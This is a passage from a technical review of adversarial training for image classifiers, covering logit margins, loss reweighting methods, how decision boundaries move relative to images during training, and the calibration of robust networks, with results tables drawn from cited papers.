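β is the margin at which the weight is one half, and γ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. For ordinary adversarial training, Wang and colleagues used γ = 10 and β = −0.5. An attacked image with a probability margin of −1 then has a weight of 0.99, and one exactly on the boundary has a weight of 0.007. With these settings, MAIL mostly emphasises images that the attack has pushed well past the boundary, rather than those closest to it.

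A third method, MART, treats misclassified images as the important ones and changes the loss for them. The table compares all three with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and a budget of 8/255. The 2021 figures are from Wang and colleagues and the 2022 figures from Kanai and colleagues.

| Method | PGD (2021) | AutoAttack (2021) | AutoAttack (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
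| Plain adversarial training | 48.91% | 44.90% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 33.35% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 55.25% | 44.22% | 39.6% |
| MART | 53.50% | 48.40% | 46.9% |

All three methods beat plain adversarial training under PGD. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT is more than ten points worse than plain adversarial training in both sets of tests. MAIL is less than a point behind in the first set, which is within the variation between runs, but more than eight points behind in the second. MART is ahead in one set and slightly behind in the other. The two groups used different training settings, and even their plain networks differ by three points, so the ranking is uncertain, especially for MART.

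To find the cause, Kanai and colleagues examined the margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images. After plain adversarial training, the distribution of margins had two peaks. After GAIRAT, MAIL, MART or MMA (a method that aims to enlarge the input distance), it had only one, close to zero and sharper than before. The extra weight on hard images did not raise their margins, and the margins of easy images fell because those images got less weight.

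Smaller margins would not have made these networks less robust if the slopes had fallen as much. To check this, Kanai and colleagues compared each image's margin with an estimate of how much an attacker could reduce it. The estimate is ε times the sum of the correct logit's gradient norm and the largest gradient norm among all the logits. In most of the reweighted networks, more images had margins below this estimate than after plain adversarial training, and networks with many such images tended to do badly under AutoAttack. The gradient at a single point can't guarantee anything about the whole region, but the pattern supports their explanation.

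GAIRAT's high scores under PGD depend partly on the scale of its logits. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 inside the attack, which doesn't change any prediction. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. For plain adversarial training, the attack was strongest without scaling.

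Scaling the logits probably changes the direction of the gradients. Hitaj and colleagues suggest that it strengthens them, but their attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a larger gradient in the same direction would make no difference. PGD on cross-entropy lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones, each in proportion to its probability. When the logits are close together, the wrong classes have similar probabilities, so the attack targets all of them about equally. Multiplying the logits by 10 concentrates the attack on the most probable wrong class. This would also explain why an attack on the logit margin, which targets that class from the start, reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 39.9% in the tests of Wang and colleagues.

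Reweighting sometimes helps. When Wang and colleagues combined MAIL with TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output probabilities, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.1% to 50.6%. In this version the weights apply only to the penalty, so every clean image still counts fully in the cross-entropy part of the loss. The weights are also much more even, with the largest about seven times the smallest. Both differences should protect the margins of easy images, though Wang and colleagues didn't test them separately.

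### Raising the small margins

If weighting fails because the hard images don't gain margin, a different loss might help them more. Kanai and colleagues propose the switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR). It ranks the attacked images in each training batch by logit margin and uses cross-entropy for those with larger margins. Those with the smallest margins get the one-vs-the-rest loss,

loss = −z_y + Σ ln(1 + e^(z_k)),

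where the sum runs over all classes. This loss asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class, and it is never smaller than cross-entropy.

Kanai and colleagues compared the two losses using a simplified problem with no images or network. The logits of a single example start at zero and move directly down the slope of the loss, an idealised form of training called gradient flow. Here, w is the weight of the example, t is the training time and m is the margin.

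With cross-entropy, once the correct class is well ahead, the margin grows at a rate of about K·w·e^(−m). The solution is approximately

m ≈ ln(K·w·t).

With the one-vs-the-rest loss, the correct logit grows at a rate of about w·e^(−z_y) and reaches about ln(w·t). Each wrong logit falls to about −ln(w·t) in the same way, so

m ≈ 2·ln(w·t).

The ratio of the two margins slowly approaches 2 as t grows, whatever the weights and the number of classes. With ten classes and a weight of 1, the margins at t = 1,000 are about 9.2 and 13.8, a ratio of 1.5.

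The formulas also show why weighting cross-entropy has so little effect on the margin. The weight is inside the logarithm, so making it ten times larger adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the margin, however long training lasts. In a long training run, changing the loss has a much larger effect than changing the weight.

The simplified problem has no attacker and lets the logits of each image move independently, which a real network can't do. Even so, the ratios measured in adversarial training were between 1.5 and 2 on several datasets. Larger margins wouldn't help if the slopes had grown as much, but on most of the datasets SOVR left fewer images with margins smaller than the estimated amount an attacker could remove.

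The gains in accuracy under AutoAttack are modest but consistent. All the results are averages of three runs with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Plain, clean | SOVR, clean | Plain, AutoAttack | SOVR, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 81.6% | 81.9% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 85.6% | 85.0% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, 18 layers | 89.8% | 90.0% | 45.6% | 48.5% |
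| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 53.0% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 24.3% |

TRADES alone does about as well as SOVR, with 48.8% on the network in the first row, and combining the two gives 49.8%. SOVR also helps when training includes a million synthetic images, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.3% to 60.9%. The synthetic images make a larger difference than the change of loss.

Raising the margins of more images doesn't keep improving robustness. Kanai and colleagues varied the share of each batch that gets the one-vs-the-rest loss. The average margin on CIFAR-10 training images grew as that share rose to 100%, but robust accuracy on test images peaked when the share was 40%. Beyond that point, the network continued to improve on attacked training images without a matching improvement on new ones.

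## Does the boundary itself move closer to the test examples?

Adversarial training leaves the decision boundary farther from test images, on average, than standard training does, even though the logit margins are smaller. Some images are exceptions. Most papers on this question use "margin" for the input distance, but this report uses "distance".

### Distances over the course of training

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate distances to the decision boundary after every epoch, on 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. If DeepFool failed to change a prediction, they added random noise to the image and tried again.

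Their main example is a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Before training, the boundary is very close to the images. During standard training, the average distance from the images to the boundary rises sharply in the first epoch and then falls over the remaining 39, steeply at first. It falls about equally for training and test images.

Overfitting doesn't explain this well, because the distance falls while the test error is still improving. Mickisch and colleagues also considered whether the network might be too small to combine high accuracy with large distances. They rejected this explanation because the same architecture behaves differently under adversarial training. The argument is strongest on MNIST, where both kinds of training bring the test error close to zero.

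Adversarial training replaced half the images in each batch with PGD versions, using an ℓ∞ budget. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance from test examples to the boundary stays much higher than under standard training, and its slight decline starts later. On MNIST, the average distance tends to rise, and in ℓ2 it is nearly twice that of the standard network.

The ℓ2 result is notable because the training attack was limited in the ℓ∞ norm. A classifier that resists every ℓ∞ change up to ε also resists every ℓ2 change up to ε, since no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's ℓ2 length. But this guarantee is very weak, because an ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 length many times larger than ε.

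Misclassified images are closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary keeps approaching them under both standard and adversarial training. Distance for a misclassified image is measured to the nearest point where the prediction changes to any other class. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that minimizing the loss pulls the boundary toward misclassified images to correct them. When the boundary passes such an image, the image becomes correctly classified but is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correct images. They found that this explains only part of the fall in that average under standard training.

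The adversarial training results cover only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Mickisch and colleagues report the same decline under standard training on CIFAR-10, but leave the details for a later version of the paper. DeepFool can overestimate distances considerably, so the direction of the trends is more reliable than their size.

### The smallest distance and the average

The average distance to the boundary can fall while the smallest distance rises, as Wu and Yu found when they trained a linear classifier on handwritten 0s and 1s. To see how, suppose one class has nine examples at (3, 0) and one at (0.2, 1), the other class is its mirror image, and the boundary is a straight line through the origin.

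| Boundary | Distance of the nine | Distance of the one | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.72 |
| Tilted to maximise the smallest distance | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Tilting the line puts the boundary five times farther from the closest example but much closer to nearly all the others. Standard training of a linear classifier moves toward the tilted line, which is the support vector machine's solution.

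Wu and Yu found the same opposing trends in nonlinear networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They estimated each image's ℓ2 distance to the boundary by dividing its logit gap by the largest gradient norm of that gap at randomly sampled points near the image. Random sampling can miss the point where the gap changes fastest, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the distance.

They then tried to raise the average distance directly. Their method rewards distance in feature space, up to a cap, and penalises layers that stretch their inputs, so that images whose features are far apart must also be far apart themselves. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the estimated average distance rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while clean accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%.

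The method's apparent robustness on MNIST needs more caution, because accuracy barely falls when the attack budget quadruples, which suggests that PGD is failing to find the adversarial examples. One convolutional network trained this way scored 97.9% under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 97.3% with a budget of 2. With standard training, the same network still scored 87.5% at the larger budget, whereas another network with standard training in the same paper fell to 22.6%.

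Robustness to an attacker with a fixed budget depends on how many images are farther from the boundary than that budget, not on the average or smallest distance. Robust accuracy at several budgets therefore gives a rough distribution of distances. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, report this accuracy for a large CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack. After adversarial training, 71.2% of test images were correctly classified and farther than 4/255 from the boundary in the ℓ∞ norm, 53.2% farther than 8/255, and 16.1% farther than 16/255.

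By comparison, a smaller network that Xu and colleagues had partly trained in the standard way had no robust accuracy at 8/255. Most of the correctly classified images they measured were within 4/255 of its boundary. The architectures differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in distance.

### A measurement that seems to disagree

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, used DeepFool to measure mean distances to the boundary on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of network. The first column gives the norm used to limit the training attack.

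| Network and training | Mean ℓ2 distance | Mean ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.179 | 0.0227 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (ℓ2) | 0.659 | 0.0824 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (ℓ∞) | 0.102 | 0.0139 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (ℓ2) | 1.373 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (ℓ∞) | 1.18 | 0.303 |

Three of the four adversarially trained networks have much larger distances to the boundary than their standard counterparts. The exception is the ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, whose mean ℓ∞ distance is below both its training budget and the standard network's mean. Yet it classified 57% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, compared with 7% for the standard network. Garaev and colleagues conclude that their way of testing the models may be unreliable.

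A robust network can have a mean distance below the budget. If 57% of images are farther than ε from the boundary and the rest are right next to it, the mean can be as low as 0.57ε. For a mean of 0.0139, the budget must then be at most 0.024. If the budget was the common 8/255, or 0.031, no more than 44% of the images could be farther away than that, and PGD would have missed a boundary within the budget for at least 13% of images.

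DeepFool can only overestimate a distance, so its errors can't explain why 0.0139 is so low. They could explain why the standard network's mean is higher, if DeepFool overestimated that network's distances by more. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 94% of clean images correctly. For similar networks, Seguin and colleagues reported 74% and Kanai and colleagues reported 81.6%, so the attack used to train this one may have been unusually weak.

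The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's mean distance of 0.303, by contrast, is probably an overestimate. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 reduced the network's accuracy to 5.2%, so a change of 0.25 or less fools it on nearly every image it normally gets right. The anomalous ResNet-18 is therefore only weak evidence against the general pattern, and the large ratios for the other networks don't reliably show how much adversarial training helps.

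### Why the boundary can approach an image during adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss but doesn't directly increase an image's distance to the boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proved in *MMA Training* that the effect on an image depends on whether this distance exceeds the perturbation budget.

Suppose that an image's logit margin falls to 1 − 2δ after the worst change of size δ. It reaches zero at δ = 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. If the budget is 1, the attacked margin is −1. Two different updates could both raise that attacked margin to −0.5:

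| | Margin after a change of size δ | Margin at the budget, δ = 1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 − 2δ | −1 | 0.50 |
| Update A | 1 − 1.5δ | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| Update B | 0.2 − 0.7δ | −0.5 | 0.29 |

Both updates improve the attacked margin equally, but update B brings the boundary closer to the image. It reduces the clean margin to a fifth and the slope only to about a third, so the lower slope doesn't make up for the lost margin.

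The boundary can't move closer to an image if the attack budget equals the distance between them. The attacked point is then on the boundary, and an update that raises the worst-case margin leaves every point within the old distance correctly classified. If the budget is smaller than the distance, the attack stops before the boundary and training pushes that stopping point outward, which Ding and colleagues describe as increasing a lower bound on the distance. If the budget is larger, training increases only an upper bound, and the boundary may move either way. The theorem assumes that an update improves the worst case for that particular image, which an update averaged over a whole batch may not do.

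They checked the prediction by tracking 500 CIFAR-10 training images through adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. They estimated each image's distance to the boundary with DDN, an attack that searches for small ℓ2 changes that alter the classification. The average distance rose, and some images ended up more than 2.5 from the boundary. But many stayed near it throughout, and 37.8% ended within 0.05 of it.

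Ding and colleagues interpret this as training neglecting hard images. But their definition sets a misclassified image's distance to zero, and the budget is five times the 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues used on the same dataset. Many of the 37.8% were therefore probably misclassified, so the figure doesn't show how many correct predictions were fragile.

A separate experiment supports the theorem more directly. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 failed, and the network classified only 10.9% of clean images correctly, about the same as random guessing. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero over 50 epochs, the same method reached 58.4%. Starting small keeps the budget below the distance to the boundary for more images early on, although it also makes early training easier in general.

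### Measuring the boundary's speed

Xu and colleagues calculated how fast the boundary moves relative to each image during training. They take the boundary point nearest to the image and compute how the current update changes the logit margin there:

speed = (rate at which the margin rises at the nearest boundary point) / (ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient there).

When distance is measured in ℓ∞, the gradient is measured in the ℓ1 norm, as in the linear formula. If an update raises the margin at the boundary point by 0.02 and the gradient's norm is 4, the boundary moves about 0.005, or 1.3/255, away from the image. If the update lowers the margin there, the speed is negative and the boundary moves closer.

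Xu and colleagues applied the formula to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using FAB to find the nearest boundary points. They computed a single step of adversarial training from each of two starting networks, using ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The first network had received some standard training and had no robust accuracy. The second had received some adversarial training and classified 42% of images correctly under PGD.

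In the first network, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images within 8/255 of it, and in the second, to 29.4%. The update was computed on those same images, so this isn't a failure to generalise to new ones. Correcting one image can require weight changes that make another more vulnerable.

The experiment covers only one update on one batch for each network. Training takes thousands of steps, and later steps can reverse the movement. The percentages therefore show that images compete during training, but not that 29% of them end up closer to the boundary than they started.

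### Training on the distances themselves

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, gives each image its own budget. It treats an image as follows:

1. If the network misclassifies the image, train on the unaltered version.
2. Otherwise, attack it with PGD, using its stored budget, and search along the direction of the attack for the point where the prediction changes.
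3. Store the distance to that point as the image's new budget.
4. If the distance is below a chosen cap, train on the point just found.

Raising the correct class's margin at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary past that point, away from the image. Training there sets the budget to the image's current distance from the boundary, the case in which the theorem guarantees an improvement. Ding and colleagues also kept some loss on the unaltered images. Without it, the loss changed so little around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

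In the experiment with 500 training images, MMA reduced the share of examples within 0.05 of the boundary from 37.8% to 20.4%. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the MMA version with a cap of 32/255 scored 47.2% at a budget of 8/255, while adversarial training at that fixed budget scored 46.5%. At 16/255, MMA's lead grew to 18.9% against 12.3%. These results came from many PGD attacks, including some built on other networks.

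Dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), the method of Xu and colleagues, gives priority to images with small distances. It adds a cost for each correctly classified image at distance R:

cost = (1/α)·e^(−αR) if R is below a cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

The loss falls as the distance between an image and the boundary grows, and it falls fastest when the distance is small, so training reduces the loss most by moving the boundary away from the images closest to it. To save computing time, DyART replaces the highest wrong logit with a smooth maximum over all the wrong logits. This maximum is never lower than the highest wrong logit, so the boundary it defines is at least as close to the image as the real boundary.

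Among correctly classified images within 4/255 of the boundary, DyART cut the share that the boundary was approaching from 29.2% to 15.3% on the network that started with standard training. Its effect after full training is smaller. The table below shows the distribution of ℓ∞ distances from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary, calculated from the differences between the AutoAttack accuracies that Xu and colleagues measured at successive budgets.

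| Method | Misclassified | Up to 4/255 | 4/255 to 8/255 | 8/255 to 16/255 | Over 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14.4% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 37.1% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 17.1% | 12.2% | 16.4% | 32.7% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 16.8% | 18.8% | 20.4% | 30.2% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 14.5% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 33.9% | 20.8% |

MMA was designed to move the boundary away from correctly classified images, but in this comparison it leaves more of them close to the boundary than plain adversarial training does. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is also lower, at 44.0% compared with 53.2%. These results contrast with the earlier ones under PGD, although the networks and training settings also differ.

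DyART improves on adversarial training, with 54.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and almost the same clean accuracy. But the share of images within 4/255 of the boundary hardly changes, and the largest increase is in images farther than 16/255 from it, which were not the priority.

The settings may explain why. Xu and colleagues used α = 3 and a cut-off of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The strength of the push on an image is e^(−αR), where R is its distance from the boundary, so an image at the cut-off still gets e^(−0.19), or 83%, of the push on an image at the boundary. DyART therefore favours the smallest distances only slightly within the cut-off. A larger α would favour them more strongly, but might make the results worse for other images.

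### The increase depends on direction

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* restricts DeepFool to one band of spatial frequencies at a time and measures the ℓ2 distance to the boundary within that band. Low frequencies correspond to smooth shading and high frequencies to fine detail.

In standard networks for MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary is close to the test examples along low frequencies and far away along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances are more even. Adversarial training increases the distance most along high frequencies on all three datasets. This is odd for CIFAR-10, because the training attack changed the images almost entirely in the low frequencies.

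The paper's explanation is that a network builds boundaries only along the features it uses to tell classes apart. To test this, the experimenters removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original test images, but its boundary moved far away along the removed frequencies. Adversarial training could have a similar effect by making fine detail less useful for lowering the loss, even without changing that detail much.

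An artificial dataset shows how small shifts of the examples in one direction can greatly change their distance to the boundary in another. Each example had two useful features and many noisy ones. Along one useful feature, the classes alternated in widely spaced bands. Along the other, a straight boundary could separate them, but the gap between them was small. When the gap was very small, the network relied on the bands. When the gap was slightly larger, the network switched to the straight boundary, which drastically changed the distance to the boundary along the banded feature.

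An attacker can use the lower frequencies, where the boundary is closer, so the large increase along high frequencies doesn't mean the attacker needs a correspondingly larger change. If the distance were 1 along low frequencies and 5 along high ones, raising the 5 to 50 would still leave the boundary at most 1 away from the input.

### Can a distance be larger than necessary?

An image 16/255 from the boundary is no safer from an attack limited to 8/255 than an image 9/255 away. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued that adversarial training moves the boundary farther away in the attack's directions than robustness requires, and that this lowers clean accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training examples with deliberately wrong labels to limit the excess distance.

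Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, attribute much of the excess to using the same budget for every image. If an image is near the boundary, a large budget lets the attack move it deep into a region occupied by unaltered images of another class. Training the network to keep the original label there can make it misclassify those images. As they increased the training budget, robust accuracy improved by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling.

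Liang and colleagues' moderate-margin method therefore gives each image a perturbation budget based on its distance from the boundary of an adversarially trained network. Misclassified images get a budget of zero. To avoid measuring distances repeatedly, they used the largest logit as a substitute and gave the other images budgets of 5/255, 10/255 or 15/255. They also changed the loss and trained the network to match the logits of a less robust one on unaltered images.

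| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.50% | 47.67% | 92.47% | 50.12% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 48.33% | 91.25% | 53.44% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 47.28% | 92.88% | 51.06% |
| Moderate-margin | 85.32% | 48.49% | 93.45% | 52.13% |

Both methods designed to avoid excessive distances have higher clean accuracy than plain adversarial training, with about the same or slightly better robustness, so some of the usual drop in clean accuracy is avoidable. Excessive distance may not have caused the drop, though, because the moderate-margin method changes the budgets, the loss function and the source of the training targets together.

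The distances that Liang and colleagues measured on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images also fit the argument only partly. Of the methods in the table, TRADES had the fewest images near the boundary, the most far from it and the lowest clean accuracy, which fits the argument. But the moderate-margin network also had fewer images near the boundary and more far from it than plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was still higher. Smaller distances overall therefore can't explain its higher accuracy, though a better distribution of distances may.

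The loss of clean accuracy is also the clearest evidence that the boundary ends up in a worse place for some test images. Seguin and colleagues' ResNet-18 was 20.5 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training than after standard training. At least 20.5% of the test images were therefore classified correctly after standard training but fell on the wrong side of the boundary after adversarial training. Under Ding and colleagues' definition, the distance from those images to the boundary fell to zero, even though the average distance increased.

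## How well does the margin measure confidence after adversarial training?

After adversarial training, a larger margin still generally means a prediction is more likely to be right. But the probabilities the network gives are often lower than its actual accuracy, especially on clean images.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the softmax probability of the predicted class. With two classes, this equals 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the top two logits, so a gap of 2 means 88% confidence. With more classes, it also depends on the other logits. A calibrated classifier is right on 88% of the predictions it makes with 88% confidence. An overconfident classifier is right less often than that, and an underconfident one is right more often.

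The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions into bins by confidence and takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Suppose that two networks each classify 80 of 100 images correctly:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE |
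|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

Network A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its 20 wrong predictions from the correct ones. Network B is badly underconfident, with an average confidence of 56%, but a cut-off at 0.5 would catch every mistake. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant changes its calibration but does not change how its predictions rank by the gap between their top two logits.

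The ECE also doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), classifiers trained on clean labels had an average confidence 6.6 percentage points above their accuracy, and an ECE of 7.0%. With 10% of the labels corrupted at random, the average confidence was 4.6 points below the accuracy, but the ECE was still 6.4%. Adversarial training can also turn overconfidence into underconfidence, so comparing ECEs alone can miss its main effect.

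### Are adversarially trained networks better calibrated?

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) made the largest paired comparison in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They paired each of 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks with a standard network of the same architecture. They trained the standard CIFAR networks themselves, without extra data, even where the robust model had used some. They recorded each network's confidence on clean images, images altered by PGD and images altered by Square Attack.

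On clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the robust models were generally less confident than the standard ones, whether right or wrong. The standard models were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, including the wrong ones, and under PGD attack they were more confident when wrong than when right. Architecture also mattered, since two unusual designs gave low confidence with or without adversarial training.

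Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence as one minus the average confidence on right ones. By this definition, the robust models were consistently less overconfident. But any change that lowers all of a network's confidences also lowers its overconfidence. A ten-class network with almost equal logits would have an overconfidence of about 0.1, close to the minimum, and an underconfidence of about 0.9. Grabinski and colleagues caution that adversarially trained models aren't always better calibrated than standard ones, especially on clean data.

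That caveat seems to conflict with the mean calibration errors that the paper reports for CIFAR-10:

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The 0.67 can't be the usual ECE of an accurate and confident classifier. The usual ECE is never larger than

(error rate × average confidence when wrong) + (accuracy × average of 1 − confidence when right).

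At 95% accuracy, which is typical of the standard networks here, the first term is at most 0.05. For the ECE to reach 0.67, the second term would have to be at least 0.62, which means an average confidence of 35% or less on correct predictions. That contradicts the paper's description of these networks as highly confident. If the average confidence on correct predictions were 98%, the ECE could be at most 0.07.

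The figures under attack also look wrong for the usual ECE. PGD cuts the standard networks' accuracy to below 20% while their confidence stays high, which should raise the ECE a lot, but the reported value rises only from 0.67 to 0.68.

The paper's formula may explain the discrepancy. It raises each difference between confidence and accuracy to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the usual ECE, and larger values give more weight to the worst-calibrated predictions. For the 95% accurate network, p would have to be above 7 to produce 0.67. The paper doesn't specify p, so the cause remains unclear, and 0.67 shouldn't be compared with ECEs from other papers.

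*RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports nearly the opposite result for CIFAR-10. The ECE was 4% for a standard network and averaged 21% for the ℓ∞ robust ones. Most of the robust networks were underconfident. The only overconfident networks were the standard one and the one trained with MMA, the method of Ding and colleagues.

If adversarial training fits a network's confidence to its lower accuracy under attack, that would explain why the network is underconfident on clean images. The result depends on the attack's norm, however. Some networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were better calibrated than the standard network, but this advantage disappeared once the experimenters chose the best temperature for each network.

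On ImageNet, the answer depends on the networks compared. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) repeated Grabinski and colleagues' comparison on three residual networks and found an average ECE of 0.27 for the standard versions and 0.09 for the robust ones. But they also list an ECE of 0.05 for a larger standard residual network, so 0.27 isn't typical even of standard residual networks.

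They then compared 11 pairs of more varied networks. Calibration error was slightly higher after adversarial training (0.0068 versus 0.0056), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. These values combine the ECE with a second measure, so they aren't on the same scale as the 0.27. Across all 326 models in the study, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error.

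There is therefore much stronger evidence that adversarial training lowers confidence than that it improves calibration. Lower confidence improves calibration if the network was overconfident, but worsens it if the network was already roughly well calibrated.

### Do right predictions have larger margins than wrong ones?

A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Statisticians call it the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means that confidence contains no information about correctness, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to have the higher confidence. Grabinski and colleagues give it for several CIFAR-10 networks, using softmax confidence:

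| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | Standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 18 layers | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 28 layers, wider | Standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 28 layers, wider | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On clean images, the standard networks' confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions slightly better than the robust networks' confidence does. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 networks in the study, the two kinds perform about equally, so the lower confidence of robust networks doesn't make their mistakes on clean images easier to spot. Under PGD attack, the robust networks' confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions very well, while the standard networks' confidence does worse than chance.

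The attack may explain part of the high values. Square Attack stops once the prediction changes, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary. A robust network's scores change slowly with the input, so its confidence there is almost bound to be low. An attack that continued until the network was confidently wrong would be harder to detect.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, describe the same pattern using the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities. In the robust models they examined, this gap is much larger on correct predictions than on wrong ones. An attack shrinks the gap on images the network still gets right, but they expect this gap to remain larger than the one on clean images the network gets wrong. Standard networks under attack often have a gap close to 1 on wrong predictions.

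They use this difference to combine a robust classifier with a more accurate standard one. In the combination, the standard classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 1, and the robust classifier's probabilities get a weight α of at least one half. If the two disagree, the robust classifier's choice r wins over the standard classifier's choice s when

h_r − h_s > (1 − α)/α,

where h_r and h_s are the robust classifier's probabilities for the two classes. With α = 0.6, the threshold is 0.67. Suppose that an attack fools the standard classifier, but the robust one gives 0.85 to the correct class and 0.05 to the standard classifier's choice. The difference of 0.80 is above the threshold, so the robust classifier's answer wins. On a clean image where the robust classifier is wrong, it might give 0.40 to its own choice and 0.30 to the correct class. The difference is then only 0.10, and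 the standard classifier's answer wins.

Bai and colleagues also transform the robust classifier's logits to widen the difference between its confident and unconfident predictions. On CIFAR-100, the combined classifier's clean accuracy was 7.86 percentage points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower. This is indirect but practical evidence that margins contain information about correctness, because the method would gain little if the robust classifier were as confident when wrong as when right.

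More robust networks don't necessarily rank their predictions better. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and three runs of each. They scored uncertainty by entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes. Their main result is an area that combines the error rate e with the quality q of the ranking, where q is the AUC:

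area = e(1 − e)(1 − q) + e²/2.

A smaller area is better, but it can shrink just because the network makes fewer mistakes. Solving the formula for q separates the ranking from the accuracy. The table applies this to their results with basic data augmentation, so its last two columns are approximate. IKL-AT is a recent variant that, like TRADES, penalises changes in the output under attack. EV-AT, their own method, trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class and keep that evidence stable under attack.

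| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | AUC, clean | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

TRADES and IKL-AT resist more attacks than plain adversarial training but rank their predictions worse, both on clean images and under attack. EV-AT ranks its predictions about as well as plain adversarial training, so its smaller area comes mostly from higher accuracy. The study includes no standard networks, so it compares kinds of adversarial training but doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training itself.

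A standard and a robust network may be confident about different images even if they rank their predictions equally well overall, as Seguin and colleagues showed with their rankings. The networks also differ in which wrong classes they rate as plausible for an image. Within a single class, the order of these wrong classes varies more from image to image in a robust network than in a standard one.

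Seguin and colleagues compared the rankings with each other but not with whether the predictions were correct, so this disagreement doesn't show which network's confidence is more reliable.

### Margins as scores for declining to answer

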